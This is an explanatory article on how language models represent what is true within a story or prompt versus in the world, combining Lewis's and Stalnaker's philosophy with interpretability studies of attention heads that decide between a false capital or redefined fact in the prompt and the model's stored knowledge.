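# Truth relative to context: how language models represent what holds in a story, a supposition or a prompt

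## What it means for a statement to be true within a context

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, from which it learns a good deal about the world, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Stored knowledge, which some researchers call "parametric knowledge" or "memory", is what a model learned in training and holds in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A user then gives the model a prompt, the text it is to answer or continue. The prompt need not agree with the facts, since it may be the opening of a novel, a thought experiment, or an encyclopedia page with a mistake in it.

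Readers usually keep what such a text says separate from what they know, though not perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fiction* (2019) cites psychological studies in which people reading stories failed to question false claims that they would have scrutinized in non-fiction. The questions for language models are whether they represent this difference at all, and what happens inside them when a prompt contradicts what they learned.

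A statement's world truth is whether it is true of the real world, and its contextual truth is whether it holds given a story, a supposition or a premise in the prompt, whatever the real world is like. Its framing is the wording that tells a reader what assumption to take it under, such as "in this story" or "suppose that".

Take the prompt "In this story the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome", and four statements that someone might check against it:

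| Statement | World truth | Contextual truth |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | false | true |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | true | false |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin | false | false |
| The Colosseum is in Rome | true | true |

Suppose an engineer builds an instrument that takes a model's internal state and returns a score, and she tests it only on the statements about the Colosseum and the tower in Berlin. The Colosseum statement scores high and the Berlin statement scores low. An instrument that tracked world truth would give these scores, and so would one that tracked contextual truth, because the two agree about both statements. Testing a thousand more statements of the same sort would not show which one the instrument tracks. To find out, she has to test the statements that put the tower in Rome and in Paris, where world truth and contextual truth differ.

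The four statements cannot distinguish contextual truth from word repetition. Both statements that hold in the story end in "Rome", a word that occurs in the prompt, so an instrument that responded only to repeated words would sort the four in the same way as contextual truth. Two more statements separate these explanations: "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy" holds in the story without repeating "Rome", while "The Louvre is in Rome" repeats the word but is false in both the story and the world. World truth can similarly be confused with word association, because "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" often appear together in ordinary writing, but they also appear together in the false sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris". An experimenter must rule out such alternatives before asking whether the two kinds of truth are separable, that is, whether either can be read or changed without the other.

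A statement can be true within a context because of a premise or story in the prompt, a supposition, or a famous fiction that the model learned in training. A premise in the prompt is not stored in the model's weights, so the model has to use it from the prompt when it answers. If the premise contradicts the model's stored knowledge, the prompt creates a context-memory conflict. When the premise has no framing, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", it is debatable whether a model that answers "Rome" has followed the text faithfully or accepted an error. A supposition is also in the prompt, but the person wants to know what follows from it. The answer to "Suppose the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. In which country would it stand?" is "Italy", which appears neither in the prompt nor among the stored facts about the tower. With famous fiction, the model has to separate what holds in the story from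 what is true in the world using its stored knowledge, even if no premise in the prompt conflicts with that knowledge. For example, it learns in training both that Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street and that no such detective existed.

### What a story takes over from the world

A statement can be true in a story without appearing in the text. The prompt in the last row of the table doesn't mention the Colosseum, yet almost everyone would readily place it in Rome in the story. Similarly, Holmes has a liver in Conan Doyle's stories, though Conan Doyle never mentions one. But we can't determine what is true in a story by adding every actual truth to the text and drawing the logical consequences, because the actual truths include that the tower is in Paris, which contradicts the text.

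The standard treatment is David Lewis's *Truth in Fiction* (1978). Lewis read a sentence such as "Holmes lived in London" as short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lived in London", and asked what makes the longer sentence true. His answer uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. A storyteller pretends to relate known fact, so Lewis considers the worlds where someone really does tell the story as known fact. A statement is true in the story if some such world where the statement is true differs less from the actual world, on balance, than any such world where it is false.

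In every world where someone tells the tower story as known fact, the tower is in Rome, which settles the statements about Rome, Paris and Berlin. In some of these worlds the Colosseum is where it always was, and in others it has moved too. The story gives no reason for the Colosseum to move, so the worlds where it stays put are nearer, and the statement about it is true in the story. In general, real facts that a story does not alter also hold in the story.

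Facts inherited from the real world do not settle every statement in a context. Holmes has a liver, but it is neither true nor false in the stories that his liver is average-sized. Similarly, in a story where the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is unclear whether the tower opened at the Paris exhibition of 1889, as the real one did. Engineers could have built it in Paris and shipped it to Rome, or Rome could have held its own exhibition, and it is hard to say which departs less from history. Experimenters labeling statements as true or false in the story would do well to leave this one out.

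Inheriting facts from the actual world can also give the wrong result. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, the analysis makes this true in the Holmes stories, although nobody ever believed it. Lewis raised a worse case, "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", in which a snake reaches its victim by a bell-rope. The species that Doyle probably had in mind cannot climb ropes, so on this analysis Holmes solved the case wrongly. Lewis therefore offered a second analysis, which measures distance from the worlds where the shared beliefs of the author's community are true. These are beliefs that more or less everyone holds and more or less everyone thinks the others hold. On this analysis, the number of Napoleon's hairs is no longer true in the stories, and Holmes is right. But the second analysis can also add things that don't seem to belong in a story. The Stanford Encyclopedia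 of Philosophy gives the example of a Victorian novel that never touches on religion. The analysis makes it true in the novel that God exists, because Victorian England openly took this for granted.

The choice between fact and shared belief matters less for language models than one might expect. Experiments on truth in these models rely on well-known facts, such as the locations of cities, where the two analyses agree. A model that learned from human writing also has at best indirect access to the facts that writing describes, so the background it adds to a story is presumably closer to common belief.

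Stories and prompts can also contradict themselves. Doyle put Watson's war wound in the shoulder in one story and in the leg in another. *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (Lewis, 1983) proposes cutting such a fiction into consistent fragments and counting as true whatever is true in at least one of them. It is then true in the stories that Watson was wounded in the shoulder, and true that he was wounded in the leg, but not true that he was wounded in both. Contextual truth under this rule does not obey ordinary logic, because two statements can each be true without their conjunction being true.

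Contexts can also nest. Lewis discusses a song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman who boasts that he is best at everything. Dave is a liar in the song, but in his own tale he really is "duke of every blasted thing". Lewis thought that pretending to pretend was plainly different from simply pretending, but admitted that he could not analyse the difference. A model that plays a deluded character similarly has to distinguish what is true, what is true in the scene, and what the character believes.

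### Suppositions and the nearest worlds

A supposition is much like a very short story, and philosophers analyze both with similar tools. In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1968) extended a suggestion by F. P. Ramsey into a method for judging an "if" sentence. You hypothetically add the "if" part to everything you believe, change whatever else you must to stay consistent while keeping the supposition fixed, and then see whether the "then" part is true. From this he developed a truth condition, on which "If A, then B" is true when B is true in a possible world where A is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual world.

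"If the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, it would stand in Italy" is true on this test, because Rome is still in Italy in the nearest world. This result depends on how the middle step restores consistency. Someone who believes the tower is in France and then supposes it is in Rome could either give up the belief that it is in France or suppose that Rome is in France. Logic allows both, so choosing the first requires a judgement about which change departs less from the facts. Stalnaker conceded that this judgement is vague and depends on practical considerations.

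Lewis's version allows several worlds to tie for nearest. The conditional is true if some world where A and B both hold is nearer than any world where A holds and B does not. It is also trivially true if A holds in no world. The two accounts differ when the supposition leaves something open, such as whether an Eiffel Tower in Rome would stand on the east bank of the Tiber. Stalnaker selects a single nearest world, so either "it would" or "it would not" must be true. Lewis allows the two kinds of world to tie, in which case neither is true. His account of fiction is the same as his account of conditionals, with "someone tells the story as known fact" in place of A.

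Philosophers have objected that nobody can say in general what nearness consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives W. V. Quine's example that if Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, or else he would have used catapults. Either can sound right, depending on whether the conversation is about his ruthlessness or his weapons. The same entry notes that extra information can reverse a verdict. If I had struck this match, it would have lit, but if I had struck it in a room without oxygen, it would not have. So no fixed list of facts stays true under every supposition, and a model's answer to a hypothetical question may seem wrong only because it reflects a different but defensible choice of what to hold constant. Experiments that use only countries and capitals mostly avoid this problem.

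### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A model's answers alone do not reveal whether it represents what is true in the context separately from what is true in the world. A model that answers "Rome" may still carry the information that the tower is really in Paris, and finding out requires looking inside the model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers, from a few to a hundred or so. The model first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then reads the vector at each position and adds something to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. Experimenters call the model's internal numbers its activations, and most of the ones they measure or alter are in the residual stream or on their way into it.

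Some of the additions come from attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. A layer usually has a dozen or more heads. When a model continues "In this story the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome. In the story, the tower is in the city of", some head has to bring "Rome" forward to the final "of". Knowledge stored in the weights can also enter the stream, and would favour "Paris".

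The model converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every word in its vocabulary. It turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The difference between two logits therefore determines the ratio of their probabilities. If "Rome" scores 2 points above "Paris", it is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Experimenters find this difference useful because it can show a shift between two answers that is too small to change the word the model produces.

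A truth probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. The most common kind computes a score s = w · h + b, where h is a vector from the residual stream, often taken at the statement's last word. Researchers fit the vector w and the number b to labelled examples. The vector w is called the truth direction, and the further h lies along it, the more strongly the probe classifies the statement as true.

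Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked that such a direction comes from the model's training rather than the probe's. They trained four types of probe on statements about animals, using activations from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. All four probes scored 1.0. On a copy of the model with random weights, they scored between 0.50 and 0.58.

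They also trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations, where the usual associations between words and truth no longer hold. The probes failed on all six topics for the small, older Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the most capable model they tried. The bar was low, since any score above 0.5 counted as success.

Bao and colleagues' tests of their probes on contextual truth have the same problem as the four statements. They clearly distinguish contextual truth from factual correctness, noting that an answer faithful to a false context is acceptable by the first standard but not the second. They then apply probes trained on bare facts to science questions with a supporting passage, yes/no questions about a passage, and summaries of news articles, and the probes mostly generalize. But they report no tests on passages altered to contradict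 the facts. When a passage is accurate, a right answer is right by both standards, as with the Colosseum in Rome, and a wrong answer is usually wrong by both. The results therefore don't show whether the probes follow the passage or ignore it.

Bao and colleagues also suspected that truth probes capture an overlap of fact and widely accepted belief, and they left open whether the model uses what a probe finds. A probe can succeed because some information is present in the activations, even if nothing later in the model depends on it. Researchers test for use with interventions, in which they change an activation while the model runs and observe how its output or later activations change. In the tower example, one could run the model on the story, replace one attention head's output with the output it gives when the story puts the tower in Madrid, and see whether the lead of "Rome" over "Paris"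 shrinks. One could also push the residual stream along a truth direction and see whether the model starts to treat a false statement as true. However, a large push can take the vector outside the range that ordinary text produces, and the model's behavior there may reveal little about how it normally works.

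## A false capital in the prompt and the attention heads that decide the answer

The simplest context-memory conflict is one false sentence followed by a question about the same fact. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, built such prompts from 248 countries and their capitals. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, then asks "What is the capital of Poland?" Pairing each country with the other countries' capitals gave 62,992 prompts. They counted a response containing "London" as the context answer and one containing "Warsaw" as the stored answer.

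The prompts don't present the false capital as part of a story or a supposition, so the experiment measures only whether the model follows the prompt or what it learned in training, not whether its answer is right. Yu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-2 models and Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on a collection of text called the Pile. The largest model had 2.8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Because the Pile is public, the researchers could count how often each country and city occurs in Pythia's training text.

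These counts predicted the answers quite well. The more often a country's name occurs, the more often the models gave its real capital. They also gave the context answer less often when the false capital in the prompt was a common city such as Beijing than when it was a rare one such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Perhaps a model trained on thousands of mentions of Beijing as China's capital has more stored knowledge that conflicts with Beijing being Poland's. As model size increased, the models gave the stored answer more often overall, first for the most frequently named countries and then for rarer ones.

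### Turning one head down

To find out where in the model this competition happens, Yu and colleagues looked at individual attention heads. The version of Pythia with 1.4 billion weights has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 in all. The model computes a word's logit by multiplying the final vector in the residual stream, which includes what each head added, with a vector u that belongs to the word. A single head's direct contribution to the lead of "Warsaw" over "London" is therefore

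d = o · (u_Warsaw − u_London),

where o is what the head adds at the last position. If d is positive, the head is a memory head on this prompt, and if it is negative, a context head. This method, called head attribution, leaves out whatever later layers do with the head's output.

They computed d for every head on 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered with the stored capital and half with the false one. The value of d varied from batch to batch, but some heads consistently pushed in the same direction. They then multiplied the output of these heads by a factor α, and kept the memory head and the context head whose scaling changed the most answers. The memory head was head 7 in layer 15, and the context head was in layer 19.

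To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the memory head adds 3 points to the lead of "Warsaw", while everything else in the model puts "London" ahead by 1. "Warsaw" then leads by 2. With α = 0 the head adds nothing, and "London" is 2.7 times as probable as "Warsaw". With α = −0.7 the head's 3 points for "Warsaw" become 2.1 points for "London", which now leads by 3.1 and is about 22 times as probable. A negative factor therefore reverses the head's contribution instead of just removing it, so the number of answers it changes overstates how much the head normally contributes.

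A factor of −0.7 worked best on the tuning prompts. Across the whole dataset, turning the memory head down raised the share of context answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share of stored answers from 43% to 4%. The model now gave the false capital about equally often for common and rare countries. Strengthening the memory head had a much smaller effect, raising the share of stored answers only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention may be the wrong place to intervene to increase stored answers, because other research locates stored facts mainly in the feed-forward parts of each layer, which process one position at a time.

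The paper gives several reasons for caution about the memory head. Before the intervention, 31% of the answers contained neither city, and most of these repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". After it, the number of answers beginning "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those gave the false city. The intervention seems to have worked largely by getting the model to copy the sentence in the prompt.

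Yu and colleagues also decomposed the memory head's weights to see which words it most strongly promotes. Many were place names and nationalities, such as "Italian", "Greece" and "Brazil", while the context head showed no such pattern. They concluded that the memory head carries geographical information and not a more abstract kind of truthfulness. This fits their results on CounterFact, a set of facts about many subjects, such as which company makes a product. When they applied the same factors there, the shares of stored and context answers both fell, and the model produced more answers that were neither. Scaling another head, in layer 11, had a similar effect on capitals, though its weights had no readable theme.

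### Disabling heads in larger models

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, looked for both kinds of head in eight models with up to 13 billion weights. They kept only the countries whose capital a model named correctly when the prompt contained no false sentence, so that every false capital conflicted with what the model had learned. They measured each head's effect with a method called path patching. For the prompt "The capital of France is Rome", they first replaced "Rome" with a placeholder and recorded the head's output. They then ran the original prompt again with this head set to its placeholder output and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. If the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" shrank, the head had been passing on the false capital. To find memory heads, they replaced the country's name instead.

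They ranked the heads and set the output of those that worked against the desired answer to zero, without strengthening any others. This usually removed about 5% of all heads, which in GPT-2 XL is 60 of 1,200. Averaged over the eight models, it raised the share of stored answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Zeroing a different set of heads raised the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. The real capital, which Yu and colleagues had struggled to bring back, was therefore still available after the false sentence, even on prompts where the model had answered with the false one.

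Jin and colleagues scored the heads on capitals only, then disabled the same heads on questions about official languages, the countries of cities, and the continents of countries. Because this also changed the answers, they described the heads as universal. But the effect was often much weaker than for capitals. In GPT-2 XL, disabling the heads raised the share of stored answers to 97.9% for capitals, but only from 37.2% to 50.9% for the countries of cities. All four relations are geographical, so the test cannot distinguish a universal memory head from the geographical one that Yu and colleagues described.

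They warned that the heads may have other functions and that disabling them could harm the model, and later tests found such harm. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) applied the method to Google's Gemma-2b. The model's accuracy on who wrote a book fell from 73.0% to 33.3%, even with no false sentence in the prompt. The paper also found that heads chosen using capitals worked for official languages but not for company headquarters.

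### Heads that switch roles

Li and colleagues' main finding came from varying the false text in the prompt. Their benchmark, ParaConflict, covers six relations: capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, books' authors, and companies' headquarters and founders. It presents each fact with no false statement, one false sentence, or a paragraph elaborating on the false claim. One paragraph says that the capital of France is Beijing and praises Beijing's landmarks as the heart of France. Gemma-2b gave the true answer 78.1% of the time without a false statement, 11.3% after one false sentence and 0.2% after a paragraph.

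They removed Gemma's heads one at a time on the prompts about capitals and picked the four whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital after one sentence. That effect makes them memory heads in the usual sense, although Li and colleagues label them context heads. They then removed the same four heads on the paragraph prompts. The table shows how much the probability of each answer changed.

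| Head removed | False capital, after a sentence | Real capital, after a sentence | False capital, after a paragraph | Real capital, after a paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

The heads in layers 9 and 13 support the real capital after one sentence and the false one after a paragraph. This is a small sample of four heads in one model on one relation. Removing a head also changes the input to every later layer, so a head could write much the same thing in both cases and its removal could still have opposite effects, because later heads respond to it differently. Even so, the table shows that the effect of removing a head depends on the prompt, so a method that disables a fixed list of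 heads won't work reliably across prompts.

The effects of removing heads were also not additive. On the paragraph prompts, the real capital had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised it to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

To explain this, Li and colleagues constructed a miniature transformer with two layers and one head in each. It can do two tasks perfectly. One is recalling a stored fact about a subject, and the other is induction, where the model sees a trigger word for a second time and copies the word that followed it the first time. The head in the second layer does both jobs. When a prompt calls for both at once, the model recalls the fact if

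exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

and otherwise copies. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the word to copy and to the subject, and C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it then writes the copied word and the stored fact. Copying also depends on the head in the first layer, which marks each word with the one before it. If copying wins, both heads look like context heads. But once an experimenter removes the head in the first layer, the head in the second can no longer copy and recalls the fact instead. Removing it as well, because it was on the list, destroys the recall that the experimenter wanted to restore. Real models are far more complicated, but the same thing could easily happen in them.

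Their own method avoids both problems. It keeps only heads that help produce the desired answer on all three kinds of prompt, records their outputs in a first run, and adds scaled copies of those outputs in a second run. With heads chosen using only the prompts about capitals, Gemma-2b gave the true answer on 75.3% of the one-sentence prompts and 73.4% of the paragraph prompts, averaged over all six relations. So some heads seem to have a stable role, at least across these prompts, and they are not specific to geography.

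### Thirty-one models and many wordings

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated Yu and colleagues' experiment on 31 models. The models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, and included the Pythia family and Mistral's Ministral-3. The researchers used 47,299 capital prompts and added the other five relations from ParaConflict.

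The finding that larger models give more stored answers mostly held. Fouilhé and colleagues measured it with a rank correlation, which is 1 if a larger model always gives more stored answers and 0 if size makes no difference. The correlation was +0.48 for capitals and between +0.43 and +0.81 for the other relations, but it varied a lot between model families. For capitals, it was only +0.14 among the Qwen3 models with post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some of the apparent effect of size also comes from smaller models not knowing the facts. When asked without a false sentence in the prompt, the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book. These models follow the prompt on such questions because they have no stored answer to compete with it. The capitals are a fairer test, since models with at least 1.4 billion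 weights knew 85% or more of them.

A country's frequency had an effect in 17 of the 31 models. In Pythia-1.4b, the share of stored answers rose from 10.8% for the rarest tenth of countries to 67.1% for the most common tenth. Qwen3-14B showed no such effect, but it gave the stored answer at most 2.4% of the time at any frequency, which leaves little room for a trend. Qwen3-Base-14B, the same model before post-training, is better evidence that the effect was absent, because it gave the stored answer between 21% and 32% of the time at every frequency, with no upward trend. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly. The Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Pythia on 300 billion. Alternatively, the study's frequency estimates, which come from general word counts, may not match Qwen3's private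 training data.

Post-training had no consistent effect. On capitals, the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models gave the stored answer 41.4 percentage points more often than their base models, while the post-trained Qwen3 models gave it 10 points less often. All the models saw plain text without chat formatting, so the post-trained ones may behave differently in ordinary use.

The wording of the question mattered more than any of this. Qwen3-14B favoured the real capital on 0.0% of prompts in the format that Yu and colleagues used, with "Q:" before the question and "A:" before the answer. When the same false sentence was followed by "The capital of Poland is", for the model to complete, the figure was 71.0%, and with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" it was 95.0%. Differences between wordings were above 90 points in several other Qwen3 models and reached 89.8 points in the largest Pythia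 model, but were much smaller in GPT-2.

They also varied the text around the false sentence:

- Replacing the sentence with a coherent false paragraph increased context answers in all 31 models, by between 1 and 57 points.
- Inserting about 128 tokens of unrelated prose on plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised context answers in Pythia-2.8b from 29% to 93%. It lowered them by 28.2 points in Qwen3-4B and by 38.8 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model.
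- Putting the same prose before the false sentence, so that the sentence came right before the question, gave only 40.7% in Pythia-2.8b. This is odd if the model simply copies whatever it read last.
- Stating the false sentence twice was enough to bring every Pythia model to between 85% and 97% context answers.
- Negating it ("is not London") made no difference to the smallest Pythia, which favoured the false city on 97% of prompts, compared with 96% before. In the largest Pythia the share fell from 51% to 9%.

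The negation result is the most useful for studying contextual truth. If a model favours "London" after reading that the capital is not London, it is responding to a repeated word, so its answers to the ordinary prompts probably aren't evidence that it represents what holds in the context. The largest Pythia model was at least partly sensitive to the sentence's meaning.

The 2023 findings about size and about the country's frequency hold as tendencies with clear exceptions. The share of stored answers that a model gives under one wording is not a reliable measure of the model, because a different wording can reverse it. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the residual stream into word probabilities after each layer and found that the two answers separate clearly only in the second half of the network. This fits the location of the heads that Yu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues found, but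 it is weak evidence about whether any particular head decides the answer, because Fouilhé and colleagues did not scale or remove any heads.

### What a memory head might be

Head 7 in layer 15 is a weak candidate for a memory head with a fixed function, meaning one that retrieves stored facts whatever the prompt says. A head's weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, and this head's weights have a readable theme, but the theme is geography, and the head does not help identify who makes a product. The heads that Li and colleagues selected for consistency are better candidates because they worked across six relations. However, the selection covered only three kinds of prompt, and Fouilhé and colleagues' results suggest that other wordings could matter as much.

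The other possibility is that "memory head" describes a tendency under one kind of prompt. The reversals in Gemma point this way, and so does an experiment in which Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a true sentence about a capital together with a false one. The model answered with the real capital 97.6% of the time. But when they blocked attention to different parts of the prompt, they found it was now copying the capital from the true sentence and no longer retrieving it through the country's name. A correct answer can therefore come from stored knowledge or from the prompt, and a head that favours it could be recalling it or copying it.

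These two views are compatible if the fixed part is simpler than retrieving facts. A head might always attend to place names and write out places associated with them. After one false sentence, it would attend mostly to "France" and write "Paris". After a paragraph praising Beijing, it might attend to "Beijing" instead and so favour the false answer without changing its function. Comparing the head's attention and output on both prompts would test this. Whatever the result, a head that writes "Paris" because "France" appears in the prompt does not mark the statement about Beijing as false, so finding a memory head is not the same as finding a representation of world truth.

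## A redefined fact in GPT-2, where copying competes with recall

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, had the model complete the same false sentence it had just read, rather than answer a question as in the experiments on capitals. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The context answer is "Google" and the stored answer is "Apple". Their 10,000 prompts came from CounterFact, the set of facts on which Yu and colleagues' memory head had failed to generalize, and used only facts with single-token answers.

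Ortu and colleagues mainly studied GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The model gave the false word a higher probability than the true one on 96% of the prompts. They describe this as a competition between a mechanism that copies a word from earlier in the prompt and one that recalls a fact from the weights. They wanted to find out where in the network copying wins.

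### Reading a component's output as a score for a word

Ortu and colleagues used head attribution, the method that Yu and colleagues applied to single heads, and extended it to all the heads in a layer together and to each layer's feed-forward part. If c is the vector that a component adds to the residual stream at the last position, multiplying c by a word's vector u gives the component's direct contribution to that word's logit. Their measure, Δcofa, is the contribution to the false word minus the contribution to the true word:

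Δ = c · u_false − c · u_true

Δ is positive when the component favours the stated falsehood and negative when it favours the fact, which reverses the sign of Yu and colleagues' measure. Applying the same multiplication to the whole residual stream partway through the network gives a running score for each word, though Ortu and colleagues note that these scores can be misleading in the early layers.

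Δ doesn't distinguish between raising one answer and lowering the other. Suppose one head adds 1 point to "Apple" and nothing to "Google", while another takes 1 point from "Google" and does nothing to "Apple". Both have a Δ of −1, but only the first could be retrieving the fact. To tell them apart, we have to look at each head's effects on "Apple" and "Google" separately.

### Where the false word takes the lead

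In the early layers, the true word scores highest at the subject ("iPhone" in the example), and the false word scores highest at its own position in the first sentence. The first feed-forward part raises the true word's average logit at the subject in the second sentence from 0.90 to 1.93. In later layers, both scores become concentrated at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. They rise from below 1 to around 15, and the false word scores higher than the true one after about the fifth layer.

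The attention heads contribute more to this lead than the feed-forward parts. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurements in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found that Δ is close to zero for both in the first five layers. It then peaks at about 1.3 for the attention heads, in layers 7 and 9, and at about 0.7 for the feed-forward parts. In the last layer (layer 11, counting from 0), Ortu and colleagues found that the heads together have a Δ of about −0.8, which favours the true word.

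The finding about the subject position is less secure. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the GPT-2 prompts by topic and found that more than half were about vehicles or about computers and electronics. Nearly all of these are about which company makes a product, and the product's name usually begins with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007", so a high score for "Honda" at the subject position is not evidence of a stored fact. On prompts about arts and entertainment, neither word scored highly at the subject.

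### Heads that oppose the false word by attending to it

Heads L9H6 (layer 9, head 6), L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 stand out for promoting the false word. L10H7 and L11H10 strongly oppose it, accounting for 33% and 37% of all the negative Δ in the network, respectively.

The four promoting heads attend mainly to "Google" in the first sentence, as heads that copy it should. L10H7 and L11H10 also attend mainly to "Google", but their contributions to its logit are −1.13 and −1.05, the lowest in the network. Their contributions to the true word are below the average for their layers. They are memory heads by the usual definition, since their output favours the stored answer. Because they favour it by lowering the logit of "Google", Ortu and colleagues concluded that they suppress copying and do not promote the fact.

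This fits an earlier study of L10H7 on ordinary text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe its main function in three steps:

1. Earlier layers favour a next word that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they favour "love".
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of this word.
3. The head lowers the word's logit, which leaves more probability for other words, such as "war".

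Copying is often wrong in ordinary text, so suppressing it improves the model's predictions on average. McDougall and colleagues checked steps 2 and 3 directly in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the words in the vocabulary, attending to a word puts it among the ten words whose logits the head lowers most. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text.

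These steps don't depend on whether the copied word is true. In the redefinition prompt, earlier heads raise the score of "Google", which already appears in the text, and L10H7 lowers it. The model predicts "Apple" if that leaves "Apple" with the highest score.

Copy suppression also makes it harder to measure a head's importance by removing it. If an experimenter removes a head that copies "Google", L10H7 has less copying to suppress, so the answer changes less than expected. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 and L11H10 can compensate for each other in a similar way. L11H10 suppresses a word less when L10H7 has already lowered its score, so removing L10H7 often makes L11H10 suppress more.

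### Multiplying two attention weights by five

At each position, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and outputs a weighted sum of information from them. In heads L10H7 and L11H10, Ortu and colleagues multiplied the weight that the last position gives to the false word by 5 and left all other weights unchanged. The share of prompts on which the true word won rose from 4% to 50%. Disabling the two heads reduced that share from 4.13% to 0.65%.

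They repeated the analysis on Pythia-6.9B, which has about 60 times as many weights. The heads that opposed the false word again attended mainly to it. Multiplying one attention weight by 5 in each of three heads (L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8) raised the share of prompts on which the true word scored above the false one from 30% to 50%.

The true word also won more often when the two words were similar in meaning, with a win rate of almost 45% in Pythia-6.9B for the most similar pairs. Ortu and colleagues take this to mean that similar words confuse the model. A simpler possible explanation is that similar words tend to have similar vectors u, which makes each component's Δ smaller and the competition closer.

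### What later re-examinations found

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reran the experiments and reproduced most of the results. For GPT-2, a factor of 10 worked slightly better than 5, giving the true word on 52.7% of prompts instead of 50.3%. Multiplying the attention weights of randomly chosen heads from the same layers by up to 10 made little difference, so the effect depends on these two heads. With a factor of 100, GPT-2 gave the true word on only 0.7% of prompts and mostly produced words that were neither answer.

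Ortu and colleagues meant to keep only facts that GPT-2 completes correctly without the false sentence, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that the true word was the model's top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000. After they filtered the prompts properly, multiplying the two weights by 5 still raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%, so the main result holds.

Campregher and colleagues then tested whether L10H7 and L11H10 suppress only words that the model treats as false or any word that it is about to copy. They replaced the false word in each prompt with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should not have reduced the share of true answers, but the share fell steadily. In GPT-2, it was below 90% with a factor of 5 and below 70% with a factor of 10. In Pythia-6.9B,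 it was also below 70% with a factor of 10, and most of the other answers were "the" or "also". The heads therefore seem to suppress copying in general.

If the heads only suppress copying, the true word has to get its score from somewhere else, which in many prompts could be the subject. Campregher and colleagues found that the true answer is part of the subject in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, as "Honda" is in "Honda Aviator". With attention to the false word multiplied by 10, GPT-2 gave the true word on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others, where it gave neither word 45% of the time. The intervention increases attention only to the false word, so it does not suppress a true word in the subject. Much of what looks like recall in GPT-2 may therefore be copying from the subject.

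The results on Pythia-6.9B are better evidence of recall, because the true answer is part of the subject in only 28.6% of its prompts. On the other prompts, the intervention raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

### How much depends on the prompt

The wording that introduces the false sentence makes little difference in GPT-2. Campregher and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with phrases such as "New fact", "This is true" and "Pretend the following is true". The important heads still supported the same answers, though their strength varied somewhat. Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave the true word on 6.4% of prompts after "Assess", 3.4% after "Fact Check" and 1.9% after "Review". A reader would interpret a sentence after "Pretend the following is true" differently from one after "Fact Check", but GPT-2 mostly repeated the false word whatever the introduction.

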